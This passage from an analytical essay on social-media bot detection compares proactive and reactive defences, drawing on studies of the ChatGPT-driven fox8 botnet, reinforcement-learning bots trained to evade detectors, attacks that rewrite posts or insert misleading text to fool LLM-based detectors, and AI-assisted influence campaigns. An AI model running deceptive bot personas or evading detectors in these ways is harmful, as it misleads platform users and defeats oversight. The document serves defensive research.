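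Checks also exclude some legitimate users. Google's selfie check requires a mobile device with a camera, and anyone who fails two completed attempts has to wait 30 days to try again. Signals based on account age count against every new user. Xu and colleagues tried to limit this kind of unfairness by leaving the account owner's age, gender and country out of DEC. They found no group of users for whom it performed significantly differently, but warned that this could change after retraining.

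Platforms usually offer alternatives to people who can't complete a verification check. Google offers text-message verification to people who can't use their device, and Meta offers manual review or another way to confirm identity. But attackers can use these alternatives too, and will tend to choose the cheapest. If passing a video check costs an attacker $5 and deceiving a manual reviewer costs $1, an account costs the attacker only $1.

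## Whether training on simulated attacks helps against real ones

Even a platform that relies on hard-to-forge signals needs some knowledge of how attackers will behave. Proactive and reactive defenders disagree about whether simulated attacks can provide it, and experiments could settle the disagreement. Training on simulated attacks works if the resulting detector is better at catching real attacks it was not trained on than a detector trained only on past attacks.

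A fair test would compare a detector trained on simulated attacks with one trained on recent real attacks, because beating a detector trained on ten-year-old bots would prove little. The test should use real attacks that appear only after both detectors are finished, so that nobody can shape the simulation with hindsight. Four relevant experiments were published in 2026, but none meets all these conditions.

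### What the early forecasts missed

In 2018 and 2019, Cresci and colleagues expected bots to get better at imitating patterns of human activity. GenBot simulated only the order of the accounts' actions. In the best-known case since then, the accounts' writing changed, which GenBot did not simulate.

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts and replies. The accounts promoted cryptocurrency and three dubious news websites, one of which gave the network its name, fox8. They used stolen selfies. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, so a simple check of account age would not have exposed them.

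Yang and Menczer found the network because its operator carelessly let some accounts post ChatGPT's refusals, in which it often describes itself as an AI language model. They searched nearly seven months of Twitter posts for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 posts by 9,112 accounts. Most of these accounts were probably innocent, since 76 of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, and the researchers found the network's 1,140 accounts by searching for every account that linked to those sites.

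Existing detectors would have been little help. Botometer, trained before ChatGPT's release, rated nearly all the bots as human, so its recall was close to zero. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave even the posted refusals a near-zero probability of being AI-written. OpenAI's text detector looked more promising. On a test set of the 1,140 bots and 1,140 human accounts, its average score per account separated the two groups with an F1 of 0.84, at the threshold that worked best on those same accounts.

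The researchers then applied that threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 (41%). They examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short messages, such as "thank you", which the detector tended to score as AI-written.

Apart from the refusals, the accounts' coordination exposed them. They followed and reposted each other and shared the same links and hashtags. Two coordination-based methods reached an F1 of 0.99 on these same ChatGPT bots in Ariyarathne and colleagues' tests. GenBot's bots had evolved to escape detectors that compare accounts with one another, whereas the fox8 operator either had not tried to escape them or had not succeeded.

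The entropy signal from the GenBot experiment would probably have missed the fox8 bots. In that experiment, the artificial bots had an average entropy of about 1 and people 0.8. A rough calculation from the published spread of the fox8 figures puts the typical account's entropy at about 0.8, the same as a person's. On average, 26% of a fox8 account's activity was original posts, 36% replies and 38% reposts or quotes. A mix in those proportions has an entropy of 0.99, but individual accounts varied widely around the average.

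One botnet is a small sample for judging a forecast, and this one was found through a mistake that a more careful operator would avoid. Bots that match the 2019 forecast more closely may exist undetected. The use of language models could also have been foreseen. According to Yang and Menczer, researchers had by 2021 collected posts from 23 Twitter bots that openly used text-generating software, including GPT-2, an early language model. A simulation built around that technology, unlike GenBot, could have produced something like fox8's posts in advance.

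Operators still make similar mistakes. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) tried to reconstruct how an AI-driven influence campaign produced its texts, and part of its evidence was leaked instructions to the language model.

### Simulated posts against real bots

Researchers have since used fox8 to test whether training a detector on simulated posts can help it detect real ones. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, came closest to a fair test. They reasoned that earlier training data was unrealistic because it mostly consisted of social media posts rephrased by a language model, whereas a real operator would more likely have the model pose as a particular kind of person and join a discussion.

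The team collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 users of Reddit and Telegram, in 17 languages. Two language models, one much larger than the other, wrote replies to the same discussions in the style of each user. This gave 263,594 pairs of real and simulated messages. The researchers trained four detectors on these pairs. Three were each built on a different multilingual language model, and the fourth used measurable properties of the text. The researchers tested all four on simulated messages imitating users left out of the training data, and on fox8.

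The table gives each detector's AUC. The figures for accounts come from averaging the scores of each account's posts.

| Detector | Simulated posts | Real posts (fox8) | Real accounts (fox8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, built on mBERT | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| New, built on XLM-RoBERTa | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| New, built on Gemma 3 | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| New, using properties of the text | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.907 |
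| OSM-Det, trained on other synthetic text | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Detector trained on rephrased posts | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| GECScore, not trained for the task | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.811 |

The new detectors were much less accurate on real posts than on simulated ones, but the three built on language models still did better than all the detectors they were compared with. Part of the drop may come from the test data, because Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT had written every post by the fox8 accounts.

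Scores for whole accounts are much higher than scores for single posts because many weak clues add up. Suppose a detector flags 60% of bots' posts and 30% of people's posts. One flagged post is weak evidence that its author is a bot. But a platform that checks 20 posts per account and acts when at least 10 are flagged would catch 87% of the bots and wrongly flag 5% of the people. This assumes that the detector's errors on different posts are independent. In practice, someone with an unusual style may trigger the detector repeatedly, so the real benefit is smaller. With 20 posts per account, the mBERT detector reached an AUC of about 0.97 on fox8.

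These results are the best evidence so far that simulated attacks can prepare a detector for real ones. The test bots were real, and none of their posts were in the training data. But OSM-Det and the detector trained on rephrased posts had also learned from synthetic text, so the experiment shows that a realistic simulation prepares a detector better than an unrealistic one. It doesn't test whether simulation works better than training on past attacks, which is what proactive and reactive defenders disagree about.

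The simulation also came after the attack it was tested on, so it did not forecast that attack. Fox8 was active by early 2023, and Trokhymovych and colleagues were still collecting data for their simulation in April 2025, so they could draw on two years of experience with bots that use language models. They warn that fox8 is an easy test, because its text came from an older language model and its accounts had revealed themselves.

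Another difficulty is that Yang and Menczer took the test set's human accounts from older collections, with posts written years before ChatGPT, while the bots wrote mostly about cryptocurrency in 2023. A detector might therefore separate the two groups partly by period or subject. OpenAI's detector did fairly well on this test set but then flagged two-fifths of a random sample of Twitter. Trokhymovych and colleagues reported no such field trial, and advise against using their detectors to ban accounts automatically.

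The table also shows that a platform could easily pick the wrong detector if it relied on results in simulation. On simulated posts, XLM-RoBERTa narrowly beat the other two detectors built on language models, and mBERT came last of the three, but mBERT came first on real accounts. OSM-Det had the lowest score of all on simulated posts, yet it was the best of the rivals on fox8.

Simulated attacks also go out of date. Posts by the larger of the two language models were harder to detect, and the researchers concluded that defenders would have to keep adding text from the newest models to their training data. A proactive defender would then retrain about as often as a reactive one, but would not have to wait for real attacks to claim victims first.

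### Bots that learn

The simulated posts in that experiment stayed the same however well the detectors did. Other researchers have built bots that learn by reinforcement, trying different actions and repeating those that earn a reward. Le and colleagues showed in 2022 that such bots could learn to spread messages while avoiding a detector.

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, studied how well people and software detect such bots, using data from a five-day experiment on a small social network built for research. Four simulated influence campaigns, each with 20 bots, promoted views on subjects such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. The bots had trained beforehand among simulated users, earning rewards for gaining followers and changing opinions, and penalties when a detector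 suspended them. The researchers recruited 225 people, of whom 86 were active during the experiment, and asked them to report accounts they suspected.

The test attacks were therefore simulated attacks on a real audience. La Gatta and colleagues first tested detectors that had not been trained on these bots. Two had been trained on public collections of older Twitter bots, and others were general language models given instructions and a few examples. The researchers then retrained four of the detectors on part of the experiment's data and tested them on the rest.

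| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' reports | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.582 |
| BotBuster, trained on Twitter bots from 2020 | 0.564 | 0.600 | 0.582 |
| BotBuster, retrained | 0.567 | 0.675 | 0.606 |
| RFS, trained on Twitter bots from 2020 | 0.491 | 0.650 | 0.559 |
| RFS, retrained | 0.739 | 0.708 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B), given instructions and a few examples | 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.484 |
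| Llama 3.1 (70B), retrained | 0.709 | 0.793 | 0.749 |
| Weighted average of retrained detectors | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.745 |
| The same, with participants' reports | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.761 |

Detectors trained only on past attacks did very badly. A version of RFS trained on even older bots labelled every account a bot, which gave it a precision of 0.513 and an F1 of 0.678. No other untrained method in the experiment, human or automatic, scored higher. The precision means that about half of the scored accounts were bots, though only 80 of the network's 305 accounts were. Precision would probably have been lower on the whole network.

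Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots in five days, so the participants missed them. The participants' scores are also slightly inflated, because La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to people who had reported accurately and calculated those weights from the same reports they were evaluating. When every report counted equally, the F1 was 0.549.

Combining people with software raised precision from 0.831 to 0.871 and left recall unchanged. The paper reports a larger gain for another way of combining them, but its F1 of 0.801 can't be right, because the method's precision of 0.741 and recall of 0.746 give an F1 of about 0.74. Averaging over several rounds of testing doesn't explain the difference, since F1 can never be higher than the average of precision and recall. If the precision and recall are correct, adding people's reports improved the best F1 only from 0.749 to 0.761.

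The researchers also retrained the detectors each day on accounts from previous days. When the labels came from participants' reports, F1 rose by as much as 20%, but on some days it fell. When the labels were the detectors' own most confident predictions, the change in F1 ranged from a 3% gain to a 7% loss.

These results could support either approach. A reactive defender could point out that a new kind of attack defeats old detectors, and that a few days of user reports can start to restore detection. A proactive defender could reply that anyone who had built such bots in advance would have had the training data before the campaigns began. That reply assumes that real operators' bots will behave like the researchers' bots, which the experiment can't test because it included no real operators.

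It is also unclear how much the bots' ability to learn contributed to the old detectors' failure. The research network was small and new, so its ordinary users may have looked different from ordinary Twitter users. The study didn't include a comparison with simple bots on the same network, which would have separated the two explanations.

### Defences for language-model detectors

A detector can also be a language model that reads an account's profile and posts and classifies the account. Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, tested three small, freely available models in this role on 1,000 bots and 1,000 legitimate accounts from Twitter. The accounts were real, but the researchers simulated the attacks, either by having a language model rewrite the bots' posts or by adding text meant to mislead the detector.

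No single defence worked against every attack, and some lowered accuracy further. For example, rewritten posts reduced the accuracy of one model, Gemma, from 89% to about 64%, and all three defences meant to help it classify such posts reduced it slightly more. Orenstein and Birman therefore combined several defences. Some of the models first vote on whether someone has tampered with an account's content. If they conclude that someone has, the detector receives extra guidance before it judges the account.

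| | Accuracy | Recall | Legitimate accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 90.0% | 92.9% | 12.9% |
| After the attacks | 72.5% | 56.1% | 11.1% |
| With the combined defence | 86.2% | 85.5% | 13.0% |

The combined defence recovered most of the lost recall. But Orenstein and Birman chose its parts based on which defences had done best against the same kinds of attack, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a new kind. They tested defences against only the simplest way of rewriting posts, although they also tried more elaborate ones as attacks. They call the attacks adaptive but describe none that responded to the combined defence.

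Wrongly flagging 13% of legitimate accounts would rule out automatic removal on a real platform, because a platform with ten million legitimate accounts would flag 1.3 million of them.

In a repeat test about six months later, accuracy without any attack had dropped from 91% to 85% for Llama, the best model, and from 89% to 79% for Gemma. The researchers suspected that updates to the models were responsible. The combined defence had gained about 14 percentage points, so a drift of 6 to 10 points matters, and a platform that prepares such a defence would have to keep checking that it still works.

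### From synthetic campaigns to an election

Judging one account at a time makes poor use of the fact that campaigns involve many accounts and many posts. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, a study published in PLOS ONE that November, moved from simulated campaigns to real data in three steps:

1. Grimme had a GPT model write messages, placed them in streams of real posts, and compared several detectors. One built on the language model RoBERTa did best.
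2. He grouped the detector's results by time, user and topic, and applied this method to synthetic campaigns. The campaigns showed up as clear patterns.
3. He then applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election, and found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

The grouping makes a weak detector useful, as it did with the fox8 accounts. *Lost in Transformation*, an earlier study from the University of Münster, where Grimme works, found that unreliable classifiers could still reveal a campaign if it spread a large amount of artificial content at the same time. A small or slow campaign would be harder to find this way.

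The election data are real, but nobody knows which posts are artificial, so researchers can't calculate the detector's precision or recall. In a synthetic campaign, they know which messages are artificial and can count the detector's mistakes. Covert campaigns may have caused the increase that Grimme found. It could also come partly from ordinary supporters who used a chatbot to write their posts, or from changes in how people write that lead to detection errors. Coordinated activity needs equally careful interpretation, because legitimate campaigns also ask volunteers to post the same message on the same day.

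Researchers often use synthetic campaigns because they have little other test material. In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues attributed this shortage to platforms' strict rules on sharing data and proposed building artificial campaigns from pieces of real ones. This should keep the simulation closer to what attackers do than GenBot's artificial starting point did, but it also limits it to tactics already recorded.

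### Sampling real attackers early

A defender who doubts simulations can look for real attackers without waiting for victims to complain, by setting up decoy accounts that no real person uses and watching who contacts them. *Seven Months with the Devils* (Lee, Eoff and Caverlee, 2011) describes 60 decoys that the researchers ran on Twitter for seven months. The decoys attracted about 36,000 accounts that the researchers considered likely to be spreading spam or other harmful content.

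Decoys collect real, current attacks, including tactics that nobody had thought to simulate. But they mainly attract attackers who approach strangers in large numbers. Fraudsters who pick victims carefully and propaganda accounts that wait for people to find them may never contact a decoy.

Another option is to buy malicious accounts from the people who make them, as Thomas, McCoy and colleagues did for *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013). Over ten months they bought about 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, typically for around $0.04 each. Every account came with a reliable label, because the seller had advertised it as fake. The researchers could also study accounts before any customer had used them, whereas a reactive defender usually sees an account only after it has done some harm.

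The purchases showed that sellers registered accounts in bulk with software, which left patterns, for instance in the accounts' names and in how the software completed the sign-up. The researchers trained a classifier on those patterns and used it to search Twitter's own records, where it found several million accounts that the sellers had probably created. In their active months, the 27 sellers appeared to be responsible for 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam. With the researchers' help, Twitter disabled 95% of the accounts the classifier had identified.

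The researchers then bought more accounts from the sellers to see how many still worked. They bought about 14,000 immediately after the operation, and Twitter had already suspended 90% of them by the time they were delivered. Two weeks later they bought nearly 7,000 more, and only 54% of those had been suspended by delivery.

Buying accounts therefore gave Twitter a large but temporary advantage. To maintain it, a platform would have to keep buying accounts and retraining, which is affordable at these prices but gives sellers an income. The platform would also learn nothing about operators who make accounts only for their own use, as a government might.

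Unlike simulation, sampling real attacks doesn't require anyone to guess whether they are realistic, but it can't reveal a tactic before an attacker adopts it. Researchers can combine the two methods, and Yang and Menczer recommended something similar after studying fox8. They wanted detectors to learn from more real bots that use language models, and suggested that researchers could generate further examples once they understood what instructions operators were giving the models.

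### What carries over to a new campaign

Simulation is more useful if existing detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar bots, and the 2026 studies suggest that they often do. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested two of the older detectors on three sets of posts. The detector trained on rephrased posts had an AUC of 0.974 on the kind of posts it had learned from and 0.935 on another synthetic collection. On real posts by fox8 it scored 0.582, not far above guessing. OSM-Det fell from 0.999 on its own kind of data to 0.620 on fox8. A detector that does well on another group's simulated posts may therefore still fail against real bots.

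The age of the training data also seems to matter. La Gatta and colleagues trained BotBuster on three public collections of Twitter bots before testing it on their learning bots. Its F1 was 0.411 with the collection published in 2011, 0.476 with the one from 2017 and 0.582 with the one from 2021, which contains the bots from 2020. Lee, Eoff and Caverlee had gathered the 2011 collection with their decoys, so samples of real attackers also lose value with time. However, all three scores were poor, and the collections differ in other ways besides age.

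Transfer can be uneven even within a single campaign. Inverse's *how to tell a bot from a human* describes a 2020 study by Meysam Alizadeh, a computational social scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues. They trained a detector on some of the known posts from Russian, Chinese and Venezuelan influence operations, then tested month by month whether it could find the rest. The detector relied on the content of posts, and it distinguished the Venezuelan campaign from ordinary Twitter use much more easily than the other two. The study tested reactive detection under favourable conditions, because the platform already knew about each campaign and had examples to learn from.

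Signs of coordination may carry over better than content does. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* compared campaigns whose organisers had posed as spontaneous grassroots movements, and found very similar patterns across several continents and periods. It attributes this to the incentives of the people who run the accounts, who work for pay rather than from conviction and so put little effort into giving each account its own personality or varying what it does. A campaign also has to coordinate its messages to have any effect, whatever technology is used to write them.

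If that explanation is correct, a detector built for an old campaign has a reasonable chance of finding a new one, with or without simulation. Language models could reduce that chance, because they can give a thousand accounts different personalities with little human effort. Fox8's operators did not do this, but Fox8 was an early example of a campaign that used language models. Researchers can compare only exposed campaigns, and careless ones are probably overrepresented among them.

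## How much harm is done before a reactive defence catches up

A reactive defender who misses a new campaign can still catch it later, so the cost of waiting depends on what the accounts do in the meantime. Detection lag, the time between an account's first harmful act and its removal, has four parts when the attack is new:

1. **Noticing.** Someone realises that accounts are doing harm and that the detector is missing them.
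2. **Labelling.** Analysts work out which accounts belong to the attack, which gives the detector examples to learn from.
3. **Retraining.** Engineers fit the model to those examples, or design new signals if the old ones can't pick the accounts out.
4. **Deployment.** The platform tests the new version, runs it on every account and removes the ones it flags.

Suppose these take 5, 3, 0.5 and 1.5 days, or 10 days in total. Suppose also that an operator has 1,000 accounts, each sending 20 scam messages a day.

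harm = accounts × harmful acts per day × days of lag = 1,000 × 20 × 10 = 200,000 messages

| What the platform halves | Accounts | Messages per day | Days of lag | Total messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 200,000 |
| Accounts | 500 | 20 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Messages per day | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Lag | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 100,000 |
| All three | 500 | 10 | 5 | 25,000 |

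Halving one part of the lag achieves less. Noticing the attack in half the time cuts the total to 150,000 messages, but retraining in half the time leaves it at 195,000, so faster computers would barely help here. Sign-up checks and limits on how much a new account can send reduce the other two terms, and they work before anyone has noticed the attack.

The formula assumes that the operator doesn't replace lost accounts. A blog post, *Twitter spam and motivation to report it* (2011), asked what is achieved by banning an account that has already spammed 500 users when the spammer has hundreds or thousands of others and can create more for almost nothing. If the spammer replaces each banned account, removing them one at a time leaves the number of active accounts unchanged. The harm continues until the platform blocks the method that all the accounts share, so the relevant lag is the time it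 takes to block that method. The post called for a more aggressive, proactive system, and accepted that it would block a few legitimate users.

### Attacks that nobody sees

A platform can measure its lag only for attacks it eventually notices. Successful attacks that go unseen leave no labels for training the next detector, and Barth and colleagues' theorem assumes that such attacks don't occur.

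This can badly distort the training data. Suppose careless and careful operators each run 100 malicious accounts, and the platform catches 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. Careful operators run half of the malicious accounts but supply only a tenth of the labelled examples. The distortion is worse if engineers label every unflagged account legitimate. Then 90 of the careful operators' accounts are labelled legitimate and only 10 malicious, so the detector learns to leave such accounts alone. Facebook's rough labels for DEC, its neighbour-based detector, carried this risk, although the second stage of training used accounts labelled by human reviewers.

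The security company CrowdStrike faced a similar problem with intruders who misuse its software, for example by logging in through a customer's account and switching off alarms. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) uses examples of abuse from four sources. Three of them include only intruders whom somebody had caught: correct alerts from existing rules, cases from the company's threat hunters, and cases that investigators had found by hand. The fourth consists of attacks that the company's own staff had staged on internal accounts.

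The system raised coverage of abuse by 35% over the old rules and cut monthly alerts by 30%. In tests of its first stage, the most unusual 20% of events included all the abuse in the historical data. But these results are for known incidents, so they give little indication of how well the system would detect an intruder that every earlier method had missed.

Staging attacks is one way to fill the gap. Drew and colleagues also relied mainly on anomaly detection, which looks for unusual events and doesn't need labels, though it will have difficulty detecting an intruder who behaves like an ordinary customer. A social platform can also review accounts at random, as Facebook did when it measured DEC's effect, but this reveals unseen attackers only if the reviewers can recognise them.

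### How long malicious accounts last

Thomas, Grier and colleagues (2011), in *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect*, studied 1.1 million accounts that Twitter had suspended over seven months. Twitter suspended 77% of them within a day of their first tweet, but the researchers still collected 80 million tweets from these accounts, an average of about 73 each. Five campaigns, which together controlled 145,000 accounts, continued for months while Twitter removed their accounts.

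The 77% covers only accounts that Twitter caught, so it leaves out accounts like the social spambots of the next few years, fewer than 5% of which Twitter had suspended when Cresci and colleagues checked. For example, suppose a platform catches 600 of 1,000 malicious accounts after one day each, while the other 400 run unnoticed for 100 days. The platform would measure an average lag of one day, but the average malicious account would have been active for 40.6 days, and the uncaught accounts would be responsible for more than 98% of the activity.

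MIT Technology Review (2013) reported that most anti-spam efforts at social networks still focused on blocking accounts only after they had started sending spam.

Recent removal figures are much larger, but they don't measure lag. TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first quarter of 2026, or about 960,000 a day. In October 2026, Antipov criticised such totals because mass spam, which automatic systems find fairly quickly, may account for most of them. TikTok reports separately on covert influence networks, listing their countries, account numbers, followers and methods. Antipov objected that these reports still don't show how long a network went unnoticed, how many people saw its posts before removal or how far the material spread.

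One of the networks, from Kazakhstan, had only six accounts but nearly 493,000 followers. Its operators published criticism of American foreign policy on pages that were already popular. If each of the six posted once a day, they could reach as many people as 49,300 spam accounts with ten followers each. The six look like a tiny problem in a count of removed accounts, and also in the harm formula unless it includes audience size.

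### X's campaign against chatbot spam

X was more specific about its speed in July 2026, when its head of product, Nikita Bier, posted updates over 24 hours on a campaign against chatbot spam. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collected the posts. X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. According to Bier, most of them posted empty commentary about AI to build a following and win paid promotion deals from AI companies. He said X had stopped the attack and users' feeds would improve over the next 6 to 12 hours.

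Bier wrote that X's turnaround time was now 12 to 18 hours, and that such a problem would have lasted for months at Twitter. Bier also described a spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months, or about every four and a half days, each time after X blocked the previous method. If each method worked for 12 to 18 hours, the spammer was active for 11% to 16% of the time and spent the rest finding the next method.

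But Bier didn't say when the 12 to 18 hours begin. If they begin when X notices a method rather than when the spammer first uses it, each method could have worked for most of the four and a half days. X may also have been slower earlier in the six months.

There are few outside checks on X's account of its success. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes a user who welcomed the removals but felt there were "millions more left". Another user told Bier that X had wrongly flagged their account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after they asked for a review. A platform that removes accounts within hours of discovery has less time to find such mistakes before it acts.

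The 42,000 removals were also a small part of X's work. In April, Social Media Today reported Bier saying that X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute. At that rate, X would suspend 42,000 in under three and a half hours. The same month, *80% of Crypto Is Bots* (Okoth, 2026) reported Bier's view that no existing technology could fix the spam replies on cryptocurrency posts. In August, X found a Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. X added its liveness check in October. X may well block each method within a day of noticing it and still have a lot of spam, because spammers keep finding new methods.

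### Two influence campaigns that used ChatGPT

A single spam message usually does little harm, so the total stays fairly low even if the defence lags by a day. A covert influence campaign can do much of its harm with one convincing forgery. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on 8 October 2026 that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian campaign and an Iranian one.

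The Russian operators ran a supposedly independent research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing who was behind it. The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of its activity seemed meant to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting falsehoods spread so far that fact-checkers and officials publicly rejected them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first campaign OpenAI had disrupted whose impact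 it rated as Category 5.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The earliest article OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025, about fifteen months before the company announced its ban. The operators also posted batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

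OpenAI found that campaigns which placed false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those which relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Detecting malicious accounts can do little to stop false stories placed in established media, because the outlets and the people who share their stories are mostly genuine. Banning the operators also doesn't remove a forged document or a published article, so the harm can continue after the defence catches up.

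The Russian case is also an example of success that went unnoticed. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and these reports revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A social media platform would not have had this evidence. Operatives have reason to exaggerate in such reports, but OpenAI also investigated the campaigns' impact.

A ban may not last either. OpenAI wrote about another Russian operation, Stop News, in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported bans on more accounts that were trying to produce content for the operation. The operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

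### Whether AI speeds up attackers more than defenders

AI could help attackers find new methods faster, help defenders block them faster, or both. Suppose an attacker needs four days to find a new method after each block, and the platform then needs one day to block it. The attack runs for one day in every five.

| Who becomes twice as fast | Days to find a method | Days to block it | Share of time the attack runs |
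|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Attacker | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Defender | 4 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Both | 2 | 0.5 | 20% |

If the attackers adapt twice as fast and the platform responds twice as fast, the attack runs for the same share of the time, but the platform's analysts have to deal with twice as many new methods.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Science, 2026) that attackers could become much faster. They describe groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another and adjust in real time to people's reactions and the platform's responses, with little human supervision. Such a swarm could test many variations at once and spread the ones that work, which might cut the attacker's four days to hours. The article warns about what the technology makes possible, but doesn't measure how quickly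 a real swarm evades a detector.

Attackers already use AI to save work. The operators of one influence campaign in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Some of the spammers on X used Grok, X's own chatbot, to write replies until X blocked that method. But OpenAI observed that the Russian and Iranian campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier. Attackers were also quick before modern chatbots. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Facebook had seen them adapt to its earlier systems within hours.

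Defenders may be able to save more time. Bier says X now does in hours what took Twitter months, though Bier didn't credit AI for the improvement and has an interest in X comparing well. CrowdStrike's system is more direct evidence that machine learning can save investigators work, since it produced fewer alerts while covering more known abuse. Labelling is harder to automate. In La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, retraining detectors on people's reports sometimes improved them far more than retraining them on their own predictions.

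AI may also make attacks harder to notice, as Bier expects. In the ten-day example, a defender who used AI to label accounts and retrain instantly would shorten the lag from ten days to six and a half. But if the attacker used AI to write better messages, and people took ten days rather than five to notice the attack, the lag would rise to eleven and a half days.

So far, the evidence that AI helps attackers do more is stronger than the evidence that it helps them adapt faster. Neither OpenAI nor X has published a comparison of how long the same kind of attacker took to get round a detector before and after adopting AI.

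### Designing a detector for quick recovery

A defender's decisions before an attack can shorten the time it takes to catch up afterwards. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues argue in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) that proactive designers concentrate on making a detector hard to evade and pay too little attention to how easily it can recover after an evasion.

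They illustrate this with two signals, each of which is 1 for a legitimate account and 0 for a malicious one. The detector accepts an account if either signal is 1, so an attacker can get in with (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If the attacker has changed only one signal, the defender can retrain the detector to rely on the other. If the attacker has changed both, the account looks the same as a legitimate one and retraining won't help. The defender must then find new signals and collect new data, which takes time and money. An attacker who doesn't know which signals matter and picks one of the three combinations at random will change only one signal two times out of three, so the defender can still recover by retraining in those cases.

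The researchers extend the example to any number of signals. The table gives the results of their formulas for ten signals and an attacker who tries random combinations.

| What the detector requires | Chance that an attempt gets in | Chance that a successful attempt is a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| One particular signal looks legitimate | 1 in 2 | 1 in 512 |
| At least one signal looks legitimate | 1,023 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,023 |
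| Five signals, chosen at random, look legitimate | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32 |
| All ten signals look legitimate | 1 in 1,024 | Certain |

The strictest detector is by far the hardest to evade, but an attacker who evades it has completely copied a legitimate account. Sethi and colleagues conclude that, contrary to common belief in security, a strict detector can be a bad long-term strategy.

Their conclusion depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Multiplying the two chances in any row gives 1 in 1,024, so a random attempt is equally likely to produce a perfect copy whichever detector the platform uses. The strict detector blocks every other attempt. It becomes a liability when attackers can keep trying until they succeed, which would take 1,024 attempts on average. That would cost about $300 at $0.29 for each account with an American phone number, enough to put off a small spammer but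 not a government. A platform that makes each attempt expensive has less reason to worry that its detector is too strict.

Sethi and colleagues propose hiding the importance of some signals from attackers. A platform could, for instance, keep several useful signals out of the detector that decides which accounts to remove. Attackers who test that detector would learn nothing about the reserve signals and might not change the behaviour those signals measure. But the reserve signals don't help the platform catch malicious accounts until it starts using them.

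Reserve signals could also help the platform notice an attack. Sethi and colleagues describe earlier systems that train several models on different data or signals and track how often the models disagree. A sudden rise in disagreement suggests that attackers have changed some signals but not others. This alarm works without user reports or new labels, and one such system detected evasion by malicious PDF files. An attacker who copied every signal would not set off the alarm, and a change in ordinary users' habits might cause a false alarm on a social platform.

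## Obstacles to building and testing proactive defences

Even a detector that recovers quickly does not protect the first victims, so preparing in advance remains attractive. But preparing well is hard, and showing that the preparation worked is harder. Most of these difficulties also affect reactive detection, though not equally.

### Too many possible adaptations

GenBot varied only the order of three types of action. Even so, an account with 2,000 actions has 3^2,000 possible histories, a number with 955 digits. Real operators can also change what their accounts write, when they post and whom they contact. Biggio and colleagues accept that nobody can predict how many attacks, or what kinds, a detector will face.

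Preparing for a tactic that never appears wastes money. Suppose it costs a platform $100,000 to prepare for one tactic, and being prepared saves $500,000 if attackers adopt it. Preparing is worth the cost only if the chance that attackers adopt the tactic is above 20%. Preparing for ten tactics that each have a 10% chance of being adopted would cost $1 million and save $500,000 on average.

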